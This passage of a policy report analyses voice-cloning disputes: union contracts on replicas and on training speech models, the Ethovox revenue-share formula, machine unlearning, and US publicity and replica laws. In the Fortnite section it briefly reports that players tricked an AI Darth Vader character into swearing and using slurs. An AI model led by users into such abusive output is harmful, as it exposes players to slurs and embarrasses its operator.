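A stricter threshold wrongly implicates fewer innocent actors but misses more victims. When Kato set it so that only about 1% of comparisons between different people's real recordings passed, the English-trained encoder's wrong attributions of Seed-VC clones fell from 19.0% to 0.3%, but its recognition of the clones' true targets also fell, from 68.2% to 14.2%. The Japanese encoder still recognised 57.1%, with almost no wrong attributions. In the tests on real speech, the English-trained encoder had misidentified 24.5% of women's segments and 6.3% of men's, and the Japanese encoder removed this difference.

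These rates may not apply to English-speaking actors or to the newest commercial cloning systems. The study covers one language and 63.5% of the actors in one directory. Kato used some of the same speech to clone the actors' voices and to build their profiles, which probably made the clones easier to recognise. The software might have done better with a separate detector for synthetic speech, which Kato did not add, and it would have faced a harder task if anyone had tried to evade it.

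The study also raises a consent problem. Kato, an independent researcher who also does contract work for a company with text-to-speech products, cloned the actors' voices without their permission, although none of the audio was meant for release. The more accurate encoder was reportedly trained on millions of clips from commercial visual novels, again without the actors' consent. A union that wanted such a tool would do better to build one from recordings its members had agreed to supply.

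### Evidence that a voice is identifiable

In a contract dispute, the actor has usually named a company and a particular voice, so the software has the easier task of comparing only that voice with hers. When Kato scored the clones this way, the software recognised 93% to 99% of the true targets. It falsely matched a randomly chosen actor 2.8% of the time with the Japanese encoder and 10.1% with the English-trained one.

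However, an actor usually complains because she, or someone who knows her work, has heard a resemblance, so the actors who complain are not a random sample. Among actors whose voices were not used to make a clone, the one it most resembled had a false-match rate between 8% and 43%. An arbitrator deciding whether a voice is "objectively identifiable" should therefore treat a high similarity score as one piece of evidence and ask how the same software scores other actors with similar voices.

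Character voices make it harder to match a clone to an actor by comparing recordings. Kato cites a test by Yamamoto and colleagues on ten female voice actors, in which the error rate was 2.6% when both recordings used the same character style and 25.1% when the styles differed. An actor who believes a studio has cloned one of her character voices should therefore compare the clone with her recordings of that character, though the studio may have the only copies.

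Human listeners make mistakes too. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online performer who appears as an animated character. When the researchers paired that performer's voice with someone else's, 56% of the viewers took the two for the same person. The experiment used one performer and very few trials, so the exact figure may not be typical, but the result is a reason not to rely on fans to settle a dispute.

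The studio's files could show directly whose recordings it used. The union may be able to obtain them, because US labour law generally requires an employer to give the union information relevant to a grievance. The final IMA also requires the performer to show that the result is identifiable as her, so the files alone would not be enough.

### Watermarks and signed records

A company can also label synthetic speech when generating it. Under C2PA, a technical standard for recording a media file's origin, the company attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file. The record can establish which company made the audio, but Kato notes that converting the file to another format routinely removes the record, and that methods for restoring it are not yet robust for audio. A watermark survives conversion better because it is a signal hidden in the sound itself.

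Labels such as watermarks are most useful against companies that already have permission to use the voice. If a voice company gave each licensed project its own watermark, an actor who found her replica in an advertisement she had never approved could trace the replica to the project it came from. The watermark would have to survive editing and background music, and somebody would have to check for it.

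Voice-cloning software doesn't always add a watermark, so an unlabeled recording could still be a replica. Labels also don't settle disputes over resemblance. A studio might have a signed record and a contract showing that it licensed one actor's voice, but a second actor could still claim that the replica sounds like her.

### Grievances, arbitration and court

When a company that signed the agreement breaks it, the union can file a grievance. If talks fail, the case can go to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings courts rarely overturn. The union normally runs the case, which makes it practical to pursue a single unpaid session fee of about $1,169. However, the union can decide that a performer's claim is too weak to take further.

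Late payment is the easiest breach to remedy. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the IMA requires studios to pay within 12 business days after the performer finishes her work or the paperwork, whichever is later. A studio that misses the date owes liquidated damages, a charge set in the contract, so the performer does not have to prove that the delay cost her anything. The charge rises if the studio still hasn't paid after receiving notice. The start of the 12 days is less clear for replica dialogue, because the performer does no work on the day the studio generates it.

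When a replica is still in use, for example to sell a product the performer objects to, an injunction (a court order to stop) would help her more than money. But entertainment companies commonly have performers waive the right to an injunction so that one actor cannot halt the release of an expensive film. Depending on the agreement, an arbitrator may be able to order a studio to stop using a replica, but the union would need a court to enforce the order if the studio ignored it.

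Contracts can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Replica stayed liable to performers until a licensee took over its duties, so it had good reason to want an indemnity from each studio. If a studio misused a voice and Replica had to compensate the actor, Replica could recover the money from the studio. An actor might also want an indemnity in case someone uses her replica to make a defamatory statement and the victim sues her.

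The Replica agreement did not allow arbitration of disputes worth more than $250,000. Ordinary pay disputes fell well within this limit, since at the agreement's rates a studio would have had to leave about 78,000 lines of released dialogue unpaid to reach it. A well-known actor's claim could have exceeded the limit much more easily if a national advertising campaign had used her replica without her consent.

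That actor would have had to go to court. Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act lets federal courts hear claims that a company broke a collective agreement, and in *Smith v. Evening News Association* (1962) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an individual employee to bring one. She might also have sued under state law, as people without a union contract do, although federal law can displace a state claim that depends on interpreting the collective agreement. A court can order the company to hand over documents, but she might have had to pay her own lawyers for years. If the limit applied to the amount claimed rather than the full loss, she could have asked for $250,000 and stayed in arbitration.

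### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA challenged a voice replica whose use and source were already public. Epic Games had added an AI version of Darth Vader to its game Fortnite that talked with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who originally voiced the role and died in 2024. Jones had signed a deal that let the voice company Respeecher use his archived recordings for such work, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. His family supported the project. PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* reported that players soon tricked the character into swearing and using slurs, and that Epic had to issue a fix.

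The union filed its complaint on 19 May with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law at most private companies. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) named Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union alleged that Llama had used AI voices "to replace bargaining unit work", meaning work by the performers the union represents, without giving notice or a chance to bargain. The charge cited section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, which bars employers from refusing to bargain with their employees' union.

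In a public statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. It objected over the other actors who had matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games. Jones could consent to the use of his own voice, and his family could support it, but they could not give up those actors' claim to the work or the union's right to negotiate over it. *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, likewise described the dispute as being about process rather than the technology.

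The union had a reasonable case. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to an outside contractor. Replacing a soundalike actor with a licensed voice model is similar in some ways. Epic could have replied that no actor had ever done this job, since nobody can hold separate conversations with thousands of players at once. That argument would have been weaker for stock phrases an actor could have recorded in advance.

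Epic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday, and does not appear to have defended itself publicly since. The board seems never to have decided the case. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by 31 July, but it relied on posts on X that neither side had confirmed. Members had ratified the new IMA earlier that month, so the union may have considered the issue settled.

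Carcasole reported that in April 2026 Epic introduced Conversations, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own games inside Fortnite add AI characters, using tools that include ElevenLabs. Many of these creators have probably never signed a union contract, and someone who builds a game alone and has no employees has no duty to bargain with a union about the voices in it.

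## Consent and payment for training speech models

An actor usually discovers a replica when someone hears her voice where it should not be. If a company trains a base model on her recordings, she may not be able to find out this way, because the finished model generates voices that do not match anyone's in the training data.

The replica rules hardly cover this kind of use, because they apply when a performer is recognisable. Suppose a publisher owns twenty years of dialogue recorded by 3,000 actors and trains a model on it to voice guards and shopkeepers. If no actor is recognisable in the output, the publisher owes no replica fees, even though the actors who used to play the guards lose the work.

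An actor who negotiates alone over training has almost no leverage. If a model is trained on 1,000 hours of speech, four from each of 250 actors, leaving out any one actor would remove 0.4% of the speech and probably make no audible difference. The developer can truthfully tell each actor that it does not need her, even though it needs most of them. She therefore needs a collective agreement more for training than for a replica, where she can withhold a voice the studio cannot get elsewhere.

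The better argument for requiring consent to training is based on actors' work rather than their identity. An actor's fee for a recording session paid for one job, not for training a model that would compete with the actor for the next one. A developer could object that nobody owns the rhythms of English, and that young actors learn from older ones without paying them. This objection has some force against claims based on identity, since the model doesn't copy any particular actor. It is weaker against the argument about work, because a young actor, unlike a model, cannot play every guard in every game at once.

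### Three years, or the life of the model

Two of the union's agreements deal with base models directly. The Replica Studios agreement let the company use a performer's recordings in a base model for three years. Replica could renew that permission only if she consented again and received half a session fee.

In October 2024, SAG-AFTRA reached a different kind of agreement with Ethovox, a company led by the voice actor Cissy Jones. Under the *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement*, performers consent once, for as long as Ethovox uses the model, in return for session fees and a share of the revenue. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the deal for members, the model would be "fully consented" and provide the basis for replicas, and no contributor would be identifiable in the speech it generated.

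Ethovox also needed written consent for old recordings, whatever their source, so it could not add actors' interviews from the web to its data without their consent. The rule protects "Performers", whom the agreement defines as people who speak, act or sing "as talent". A caller recorded by a helpline might not qualify.

Replica's time limit lets the performer decide again once she knows who uses the model and what for. It also creates a serious problem for the developer, who cannot simply remove one of 250 actors from the model if she declines to renew. The developer has to stop using the model or train another without her. Performers sign on different dates, so the deadlines would fall at different times, and an actor who understood her position could ask for far more than half a session fee ($478.38 at 2024 rates). A developer that trains a new model every year or two anyway could cope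 by using only recordings with current consent each time. Replica never had to do this, because it closed about eighteen months before the earliest three-year term could have ended.

Ethovox's version removes that threat by omitting the second decision. The union told members that the deal included the ability to control the use of their voices, which overstates their control. A performer decides whether her recordings go into the model, but no clause lets her take them out again. Ethovox must bargain separately with the union before using them for anything else.

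It is also unclear how long "the model" lasts, because developers often extend and replace their models. The session fees entitle Ethovox to use the recordings to create a model "during the term of this Agreement", which suggests that a new model trained after the agreement expired would need new permission. The case would be harder if Ethovox trained the first model further on other people's speech, because the second version would keep what the first had learned without using the old recordings again.

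### What four hours of speech would earn

The agreement borrows its session rates from the union's contract for corporate and educational recordings. In 2024 they were $563 for the first hour and $148 for each further half-hour, so a performer who recorded four hours in one session would earn $1,451. On top of that, performers share at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from the model, in proportion to the hours of audio each has in it:

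payment = 0.036 × revenue × performer's hours / total hours

If the model contains 1,000 hours of recordings and earns $1 million, the performers' pool is $36,000. An actor who recorded four of those hours gets $144, about a tenth of her session pay. The model would have to earn about $10.1 million for her share to match her session pay. Ethovox also owes benefit contributions of 18.75% on both the session pay and the share.

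The table shows what the same four hours would earn as the revenue and the amount of audio change.

| Revenue | Share with 1,000 hours in total | Share with 10,000 hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $144 | $14.40 |
| $10 million | $1,440 | $144 |
| $100 million | $14,400 | $1,440 |

The pool stays at 3.6% however many people share it, so each new contributor reduces the existing ones' payments and costs Ethovox only the upfront fee. For old recordings, the minimum upfront fee is one hour's pay, regardless of length. An audiobook narrator could license 200 hours of past work for $563, while recording that much again would cost Ethovox at least $59,467 in session fees. If she joined the 1,000-hour model, she would receive $6,000 of every $36,000 in the pool, and the four-hour actor's share would fall from $144 to $120. She does well if the model sells, but if it doesn't, she receives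 only one hour's pay for 200 hours of speech.

Counting hours is a crude way to measure what each person contributed. An hour of shouting and whispering in a rare accent may improve the model more than another hour of calm American narration. But anyone with the list of files can count hours, whereas to measure each person's effect on the model, the developer would have to train it with and without that person's recordings, which would cost far more than the payments themselves.

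The Ethovox formula shifts risk from the company to the performer, compared with Replica's terms. Replica would have owed half a session fee on renewal even if its model had earned nothing. The actor in the four-hour example would receive the same amount from Ethovox only if its model earned about $3.3 million over three years. A fixed fee looks safer when the payer is a start-up, but the revenue share pays much more if the model becomes a standard tool.

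The share applies to gross revenue, so Ethovox cannot deduct its costs first. If a customer pays in something other than money, the performers get their percentage of its estimated value. A dispute is more likely over which revenue counts. The public was not meant to use the base model directly, so replicas built on it might bring in much of the income. The words "licensing, sale, or use" support counting the whole price of such a replica. A company in Ethovox's position could reply that the customer was mostly paying for one famous voice, and that only a fraction of the price was for the base model.

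### Accounts, audits and a sale

A performer can't hear her own four hours of recordings in a base model, so she has to rely on Ethovox's reports. Ethovox must send the union a list of contributors, with each person's percentage, within 60 days of adding a performance to the model. Every quarter it must report the sources and amount of its revenue from the model, and pay the performers within 30 days of the quarter's end. According to the union's guide, Ethovox would also tell the union and the performers how each licensee used the model.

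The union can demand access to the company's unredacted books within 90 days and can require a guarantee or other security for future payments. A payment more than 30 days late grows by 5%. After written notice from the union, it can keep growing by 5% a month until the penalty equals the original debt.

These terms are well suited to finding unpaid revenue but less suited to finding unlisted recordings. The audit covers records relevant to the revenue share, which may not include the training files. If Ethovox had trained on an actor's old audiobook and left her off the list, the accounts would still appear in order.

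The agreement also has the same $250,000 limit on arbitration as Replica's. The pool is 3.6% of revenue, so it exceeds that limit once revenue reaches about $6.9 million, and the union could not then arbitrate a claim for the whole pool. Individual performers could still arbitrate their own claims, because for them the limit applies to each person's dispute.

If Ethovox sells the model, every performer's consent lapses until the buyer signs an assumption agreement and the union accepts it "in its complete and sole discretion". This gives the union much more power than the 2026 film contract, under which it may not unreasonably refuse the buyer of a replica. The rule is also easy to comply with because everyone's consent lapses together, so the buyer only has to leave the model switched off, not remove individual performers from it. But the decision is the union's, so if it accepts a buyer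 that one contributor detests, her consent resumes along with everyone else's.

The agreement was to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Neither side appears to have announced an extension. Ethovox also does not appear to have announced a finished model or any revenue from one, so the 3.6% share may never have paid out.

If Ethovox did build the model in time, its duties to the contributors should have outlasted the agreement, because the revenue share lasts as long as the company uses the model and the terms are part of each performer's own employment contract. However, the clause on what survives expiry gives the late fees for session pay and the arbitration rules as examples but oddly omits the revenue share. An extension would also have made new recordings more expensive. The corporate and educational contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) concluded that October raised minimum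 pay by 9%, which would bring a four-hour session to about $1,582.

### Training terms in the larger contracts

Ethovox and Replica wanted actors' recordings enough to negotiate for them. Film studios, advertisers and game companies already have large archives of recorded speech, and the union has found it much harder to influence how those companies use the recordings.

| Agreement | Whose consent training requires | Payment for training |
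|---|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | Nobody's, expressly | None set |
| Replica Studios, 2023 | The performer's, renewed after three years | Half a session fee on renewal |
| Ethovox, 2024 | The performer's, once | Session fees and a share of revenue |
| Advertising, 2025 | The union's | Open to negotiation |
| Video games, 2025 | Apparently nobody's | Apparently none |
| Film and television, 2026 | Nobody's, but the union gets notice of some licences | Open to discussion |

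In the 2023 film talks, the studios wanted to scan background actors for half a day's pay and then use the scans for any purpose, including training, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*. The final contract did not give the studios such general permission for replicas, but it also did not expressly require consent for training. SAG-AFTRA told members that it had kept the right to argue that training was prohibited, although the contract would not mention that right. The Writers Guild had put the same reservation in writing. The actors got a promise of regular meetings about pay for training.

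The 2025 advertising contracts, which SAG-AFTRA says its members approved by 96.90% to 3.10%, set the first real limit on training. The audio contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) forbids producers to train generative AI on performances made under it, or to let anyone else do so, "without consent of the Union". The rule covers performances from any year, so an advertising agency also needs the union's consent to train on its old union commercials.

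The union holds the right to consent, which suits the way base models work. An advertiser cannot collect signatures one by one from the actors who most need work, and a developer that wants 10,000 commercials can negotiate with one party. However, the union could license a performer's recordings to a developer over her objection, and the clause does not say how the union must consult her or divide the money.

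Once a producer transfers its rights in a commercial, it is no longer responsible under the AI terms for what happens to the commercial. The buyer should then be responsible, because the standard transfer form commits it to the contract's relevant provisions, but only if the buyer signs the form. The clause does not cover a stranger who copies a radio commercial from the web, because the producer has not authorised the copying.

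Under another rule in the same contract, a producer that puts an actor's recording into the prompt of a generative system and gets back a voice nobody would recognise as hers still needs her consent and owes her at least a session fee. Her right depends on what the producer fed into the system, so she does not have to prove any resemblance. A rule on training could work the same way. The union's corporate and educational contract uses almost the same wording on replicas as the advertising contract and opens its section on generative AI with the same definition, so it may well limit training in the same way.

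The 2025 IMA, which covers games, does not seem to regulate the training of speech models. Neither side's March 2025 proposals included a rule on it, and the published legal analyses of the final text focus on replicas and prompts. The publisher with twenty years of dialogue could probably train its model for guards without asking anyone. The union might argue that training is a reuse of old performances, since game companies already owe money when they reuse a recording in another game. The publisher would answer that it had not put any recording into another game, and it would have the better case under the ordinary meaning of "reuse".

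In its March proposals for games, SAG-AFTRA asked for something like a training fee for movement. Companies would pay at least five times scale for every recorded session of physical performance whose later use they did not track. The union explained that companies could build movement models from those sessions and use them in later games without hiring the performers, and that it wanted the performers "paid fairly for that". Voice actors face the same prospect, but the proposals contained no such payment for them.

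### Notice of a licence

In February 2026 the union entered the film talks seeking pay for members when their work is used to train AI models, according to Particle.news' *SAG-AFTRA Opens Contract Talks With Studios Under Media Blackout*. A source on the studio side expected disputes over that pay and over which material developers could use. The union ultimately secured a requirement that the studios give notice and hold talks.

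According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, a producer must notify the union in writing when it licenses performances, for compensation, to an unaffiliated company for training a public-facing, commercially available generative AI system. If the union asks, the producer must meet with it under a confidentiality agreement to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

Each of those conditions narrows the duty to give notice. If a studio sells a voice company 5,000 hours of film soundtrack to train a service that anyone can subscribe to, it must notify the union. It owes no notice if it trains its own dubbing model on the same recordings, because it has not licensed them to an outsider. It also owes none if it licenses them to a sister company, or to a contractor that builds a private model for the studio's use. If the studio trades recordings for cheap software, the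 duty depends on how broadly an arbitrator reads "compensation".

These gaps matter more for voices than the wording suggests. A studio could use an in-house speech model for dubbing and background chatter, for example, and may prefer to keep its soundtracks away from other companies. The clause covers selling the archive but not training in-house models on it, which may turn out to be the archive's main use.

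The summary gives no deadline for the notice, so the union might learn of a licence only after the developer has the files. The studio must discuss the licence but doesn't have to agree to anything, so it can attend the meeting, decline to pay and still comply. The union would at least know who was buying, and could use that in its next negotiation. The Writers Guild's 2026 contract requires similar notice and discussion when a company licenses scripts for training, according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers. The studios had bargained with the writers during a break in the actors' talks, so they probably offered both unions much the same clause.

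### Why the union settled for less than consent

In 2023 the union gave members several reasons why it had not won a requirement for express consent to training. It said that none of the Hollywood guilds had won one. It also said that the courts were still hearing cases on whether training needs permission, that the US Copyright Office was studying the question, and that the union could return to it once they had answered. The union also pointed to federal labour law, which requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but lets them refuse to discuss many other subjects. The union thought it was unclear whether employers had to bargain over some uses of AI.

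Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, later said in No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future* that the union would have liked a limit on training in the film contract but could not get one even by striking. This is the most convincing of the explanations, because after months on strike, members who were out of work had more pressing demands than the use of old soundtracks.

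Waiting for the courts was a weaker reason, because performers may gain little even if the developers lose. The producer generally owns the copyright in a film's soundtrack. If a court decides that training requires the copyright owner's permission, developers must pay the studios, whose archives would become more valuable. The actors' share would depend on their contracts, so they would still have to bargain for it.

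The advertising contract also shows that a union and employers can agree on a limit while the law is unsettled. Advertisers probably gave up less than the studios would have, since few of them build speech models and their archives are mostly thirty-second spots. Even so, a critic of the film deals can fairly blame the lack of a consent clause on the studios' resistance rather than on legal uncertainty.

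Confidentiality makes it hard to judge what the union got in place of consent. The Authors Guild noted in 2023 that non-disclosure agreements would cover the promised meetings, and they also cover the 2026 discussions of licences. Studios have some reason to keep their prices from competitors, but the union may know whether an actor's films have trained a speech model, and for how much, and be unable to tell her.

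By 2026 the union was focusing much of its effort on what AI systems produce. Crabtree-Ireland told Fortune (2026) that the union wanted economic incentives to favour work for humans. One idea was the "Tilly tax", a fee that would make a synthetic performer as expensive as an actor. The advertising contract already applies a version of this fee to producers that use a synthetic performer mainly to save money on actors. They must pay the union's health and retirement plans the amount a human would have earned.

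For speech models, a charge on output has a large practical advantage, because nobody has to find out whose recordings trained the model. But a studio would owe the same whether the developer of a generic voice had full consent or had scraped the web, so the charge would not reward developers for getting consent. The actors whose speech trained the model would also have no particular claim on the money. Spending it on a health plan that pays for members' treatment may well do more good than sending 250 cheques for $144 each, but it would not let anyone refuse to have their speech used for training.

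### Withdrawing a voice from a trained model

The easiest form of withdrawal is to delete the recordings. This keeps the developer from using them in its next model, and the performer can ask for written certification of the deletion, as she can when an advertiser deletes a replica. Deletion doesn't change the existing model, because what it learned is stored in its parameters rather than in the audio files.

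To remove a contributor's influence completely, the developer would have to retrain the model without her recordings. Removing four of 1,000 hours cuts the data by 0.4%, so retraining would cost almost as much as the original training. If five of the 250 contributors withdrew on different dates in one year, a rule requiring complete removal each time would force the developer to retrain the model five times, even though no listener would notice the differences.

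Developers can plan for withdrawals of consent. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. With ten parts of 100 hours, a withdrawal would affect only one model. The method suits tasks such as sorting images, where a label can be chosen by majority vote. It is hard to see how voting would combine ten speech models' versions of a sentence, and each model would be trained on only a tenth of the speech.

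Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. For voices, the term can mean removing whatever the model gained from a performer's recordings or removing its ability to imitate her. Retraining without her recordings achieves the first but can fail completely at the second, because a zero-shot system can imitate people whose voices were never in its training data.

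In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Taesoo Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train a speech model to stop imitating particular people. A copy of the original model first generates a sentence without a voice sample, which results in an arbitrary voice. They then train the model to respond in that way when given a sample of a person it should forget, while it continues to imitate everyone else. In their experiments, the altered model no longer reproduced the chosen speakers' voices and still imitated other people well.

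Stopping a model from imitating an actor's voice would be valuable to her if she fears cloning, but it would not withdraw her recordings from training. The model keeps everything it learned from them about speech in general. The developer also needs some of her recordings to carry out the procedure, so it cannot delete them first. The model might also stop imitating someone who naturally sounds like her, even with his consent. If the developer has released the model for public download, the copies already on other people's computers do not change.

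Checking the result is also difficult. An actor could test whether a model still imitates her by giving it samples of her voice, provided the developer let her, but she has no comparable test for whether her four hours of recordings still influence how it pronounces a vowel. A contract that promised "unlearning" without naming a test would give her very little to enforce.

A more workable right would take effect with the next version of the model. The developer would delete a departing performer's recordings at once, leave them out whenever it later trained a model from scratch, and stop using the old version by a fixed date. Until then, the old version would still reflect her recordings, so she should still be paid. The Ethovox formula could be used unchanged, and if that version earned another $1 million, she would receive her $144. The developer would have to accept an end date for each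 model and could no longer build every new version on top of the last.

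## Legal protection for people without a union contract

Podcasters, freelance narrators who find work through websites and customers whose banks record their calls usually have no collective agreement. They depend on general law, which treats a voice either as part of a person's identity or as data about that person. Identity law applies when someone uses a voice that listeners would recognise as that person's, so it is the main law covering a cloned voice in an advertisement. Data law applies when someone collects, stores or analyses the person's recordings, even if nobody hears the result, so it is the main law covering a base model trained on helpline calls.

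In the US, both bodies of law have large gaps. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) used 569 recorded incidents, 2,221 Reddit discussions and 1,067 reports from people in the US to classify the risks of synthetic voices. They concluded that existing rules were fragmented and did least for people with few resources and little legal recourse.

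### The right of publicity

The right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity, comes from state law and varies by state. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court applied it to an imitated voice. Ford's advertising agency had asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to copy her. The court held that California's publicity statute covered only a person's actual voice, but that Midler could sue under judge-made law.

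The ruling applied to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. A school secretary whose voice appears in a commercial would fail that test. She might have a stronger claim under the statute by arguing that a clone made from her recordings uses her actual voice.

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law forbid anyone to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. The law is weaker against a voice clone made for a prank or a film, because those uses may not count as advertising or trade.

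Tennessee went further in March 2024 with the ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security. SAG-AFTRA describes Tennessee as the first state to protect voices against AI cloning. The act's definition of a voice includes simulations, which removes the distinction between a real voice and an imitation that limited Midler's claim under the California statute. The act also applies liability to people who publish a voice knowing that they lack permission, and to companies that distribute tools mainly meant for making unauthorized copies.

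Under the Tennessee law, the sound must be "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". In the games talks, the union had sought protection for a voice that was identifiable *or* attributable. Because the Tennessee law requires both, the goblin voice that nobody can connect with its actor would probably fall outside it too, even if the studio's records showed who performed it.

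Other laws protect the dead. California's AB 1836 requires consent before anyone puts a replica of certain dead people into a film or sound recording. The law firm Perkins Coie describes it as an expansion of existing prohibitions. New York has had a law on replicas of dead performers since 2021, and an amendment signed in December 2025 strengthened the requirement for their heirs' consent.

| Law | Who is protected | What is prohibited | Who may sue |
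|---|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people | Using a voice for advertising or trade without written consent | The person |
| New York, section 50-f | Performers who lived in New York when they died, for 40 years | Certain uses of a replica without consent | Heirs or other owners of the right |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone, and the dead for at least ten years | Unauthorised commercial use, knowing publication, and tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | The person, heirs, or a record company with an exclusive contract |
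| California, AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | Making or distributing a replica in a film or recording without consent | Heirs or other owners of the right |
| California, AB 2602 | People who provide services under a contract | Nothing directly; some replica clauses become unenforceable | Nobody for damages; the person can resist the clause |

None of these laws sets a licence fee. A person can refuse to license her voice or sue after a violation, but if she agrees to a licence, she has to negotiate the price alone.

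### What California took from the film contract

California's AB 2602, codified as Labor Code section 927, applies to the contract a person signs before anyone uses her replica. A replica clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done herself, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person did not have suitable representation. The rule covers new replica performances recorded from 1 January 2025 and leaves the rest of the contract in force.

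The law sets fairly demanding standards for representation by a lawyer or union. According to Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers*, a lawyer must have negotiated the person's replica rights, and the commercial terms must appear clearly and conspicuously in a document the person signed. A union must have a collective agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

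Several of these terms come from union bargaining. The Joint Policy Committee (2024) noted that the "reasonably specific" wording mirrors the 2023 film contract. That contract also has a counterpart to the clear and conspicuous terms. The bill's exception for uses that keep the "fundamental character" of the recorded performance resembles the contract's exception for material that stays substantially as scripted or performed. The Motion Picture Association had objected that the bill would interfere with ordinary post-production, but it became neutral after legislators amended the bill.

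The California law is easier to satisfy than the contract. A clause fails only if it meets all three conditions, so either a specific description or representation is enough to save it. A company can therefore enforce a specific clause against a narrator who had no lawyer, or a vague one against a narrator whose lawyer negotiated it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) described the test the same way while the bill was before the legislature, but SAG-AFTRA has described the bill as requiring both a specific description and representation.

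Section 927 adopts the union contract's rule about describing how a replica will be used, but not its rules about pay and enforcement. If a bank hires someone to answer its phones and her contract lets a replica of her voice "answer customers' questions about the bank's accounts", that description is probably specific enough. The bank could then use the replica for years without paying her anything more, and nothing in section 927 would require it to delete the model when she left. A film actor would have a minimum rate and a union to check the payment.

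Section 927 also protects only people who contract to provide services. Someone who accepts an app's terms and reads a few sentences into her phone isn't working for the app, so she could not use section 927 to escape a vague clause in those terms. According to SAG-AFTRA, Illinois passed a contract law in 2024 with the same protections. New York has a similar law, in force since January 2025.

### The federal NO FAKES Act

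The NO FAKES Act, which is not yet law, would give everyone in the US a federal right over replicas of their voice and appearance. SAG-AFTRA helped draft the first version in 2023 with the recording industry and the Motion Picture Association. The bill's sponsors introduced a revised version in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*).

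On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Her fellow Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), although he had voted for the bill in committee. The Senate does not appear to have acted on it since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

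The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which the committee reported on 24 June, treats the right as property that a living person can license but not sell. A licence can last at most ten years. It must be in writing, carry the person's signature and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A licence from a child can last at most five years, ends when the child turns 18 and needs court approval.

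Unlike AB 2602, the bill would not let a lawyer's involvement make up for a vague description. It exempts licences under a collective agreement "that addresses digital replicas", however well or badly the agreement does so. The non-union narrator would automatically get a ten-year limit, while the film actor would have only the limit, if any, that her union or agent had negotiated. Congress presumably wants to leave existing union agreements alone, which is sensible when the union has won better terms but less so when it has conceded something.

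The committee also added wording to stop anyone from acquiring a living person's right through bankruptcy or a court order. This would keep a singer's creditors from seizing the right to her voice. The wording does not clearly settle what happens when a bankrupt voice company tries to sell the licences it holds, because those are permissions people have already given.

The bill would make people liable for knowingly making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The injured person could recover either a fixed sum or her losses plus the violator's profits, whichever was greater. An advertising agency that put a podcaster's cloned voice into three commercials would owe at least $75,000 ($25,000 per work), while an individual who posted the same clips would owe at least $15,000. A winning plaintiff would also recover her lawyers' fees, which matters a good deal to someone without a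 union to run the case.

Makers of cloning tools would face much less liability. The bill covers products designed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, products with little other commercial use, and products that a company markets for that purpose. A website selling imitations of named cartoon actors, like those Tara Strong described, could well be liable, but a general service that clones any voice a user uploads probably would not be. The bill also does not regulate training, so a developer could train a base model on a person's recordings without infringing the new right.

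Under one amendment, a user would not be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance to a person's voice if the person had no public recognition or her voice had no commercial value. The school secretary therefore could not object to an accidental soundalike, but a well-known actor could once the user knew about the resemblance, even though the film and games contracts do not treat such a voice as a replica.

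### Speech, platforms and state law

Supporters present the bill as protection for everyone. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that AI should not give scammers "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness". The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, also backs the bill (RIAA, *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Its members have a direct interest because they could sue over replicas of artists they have under exclusive recording contracts.

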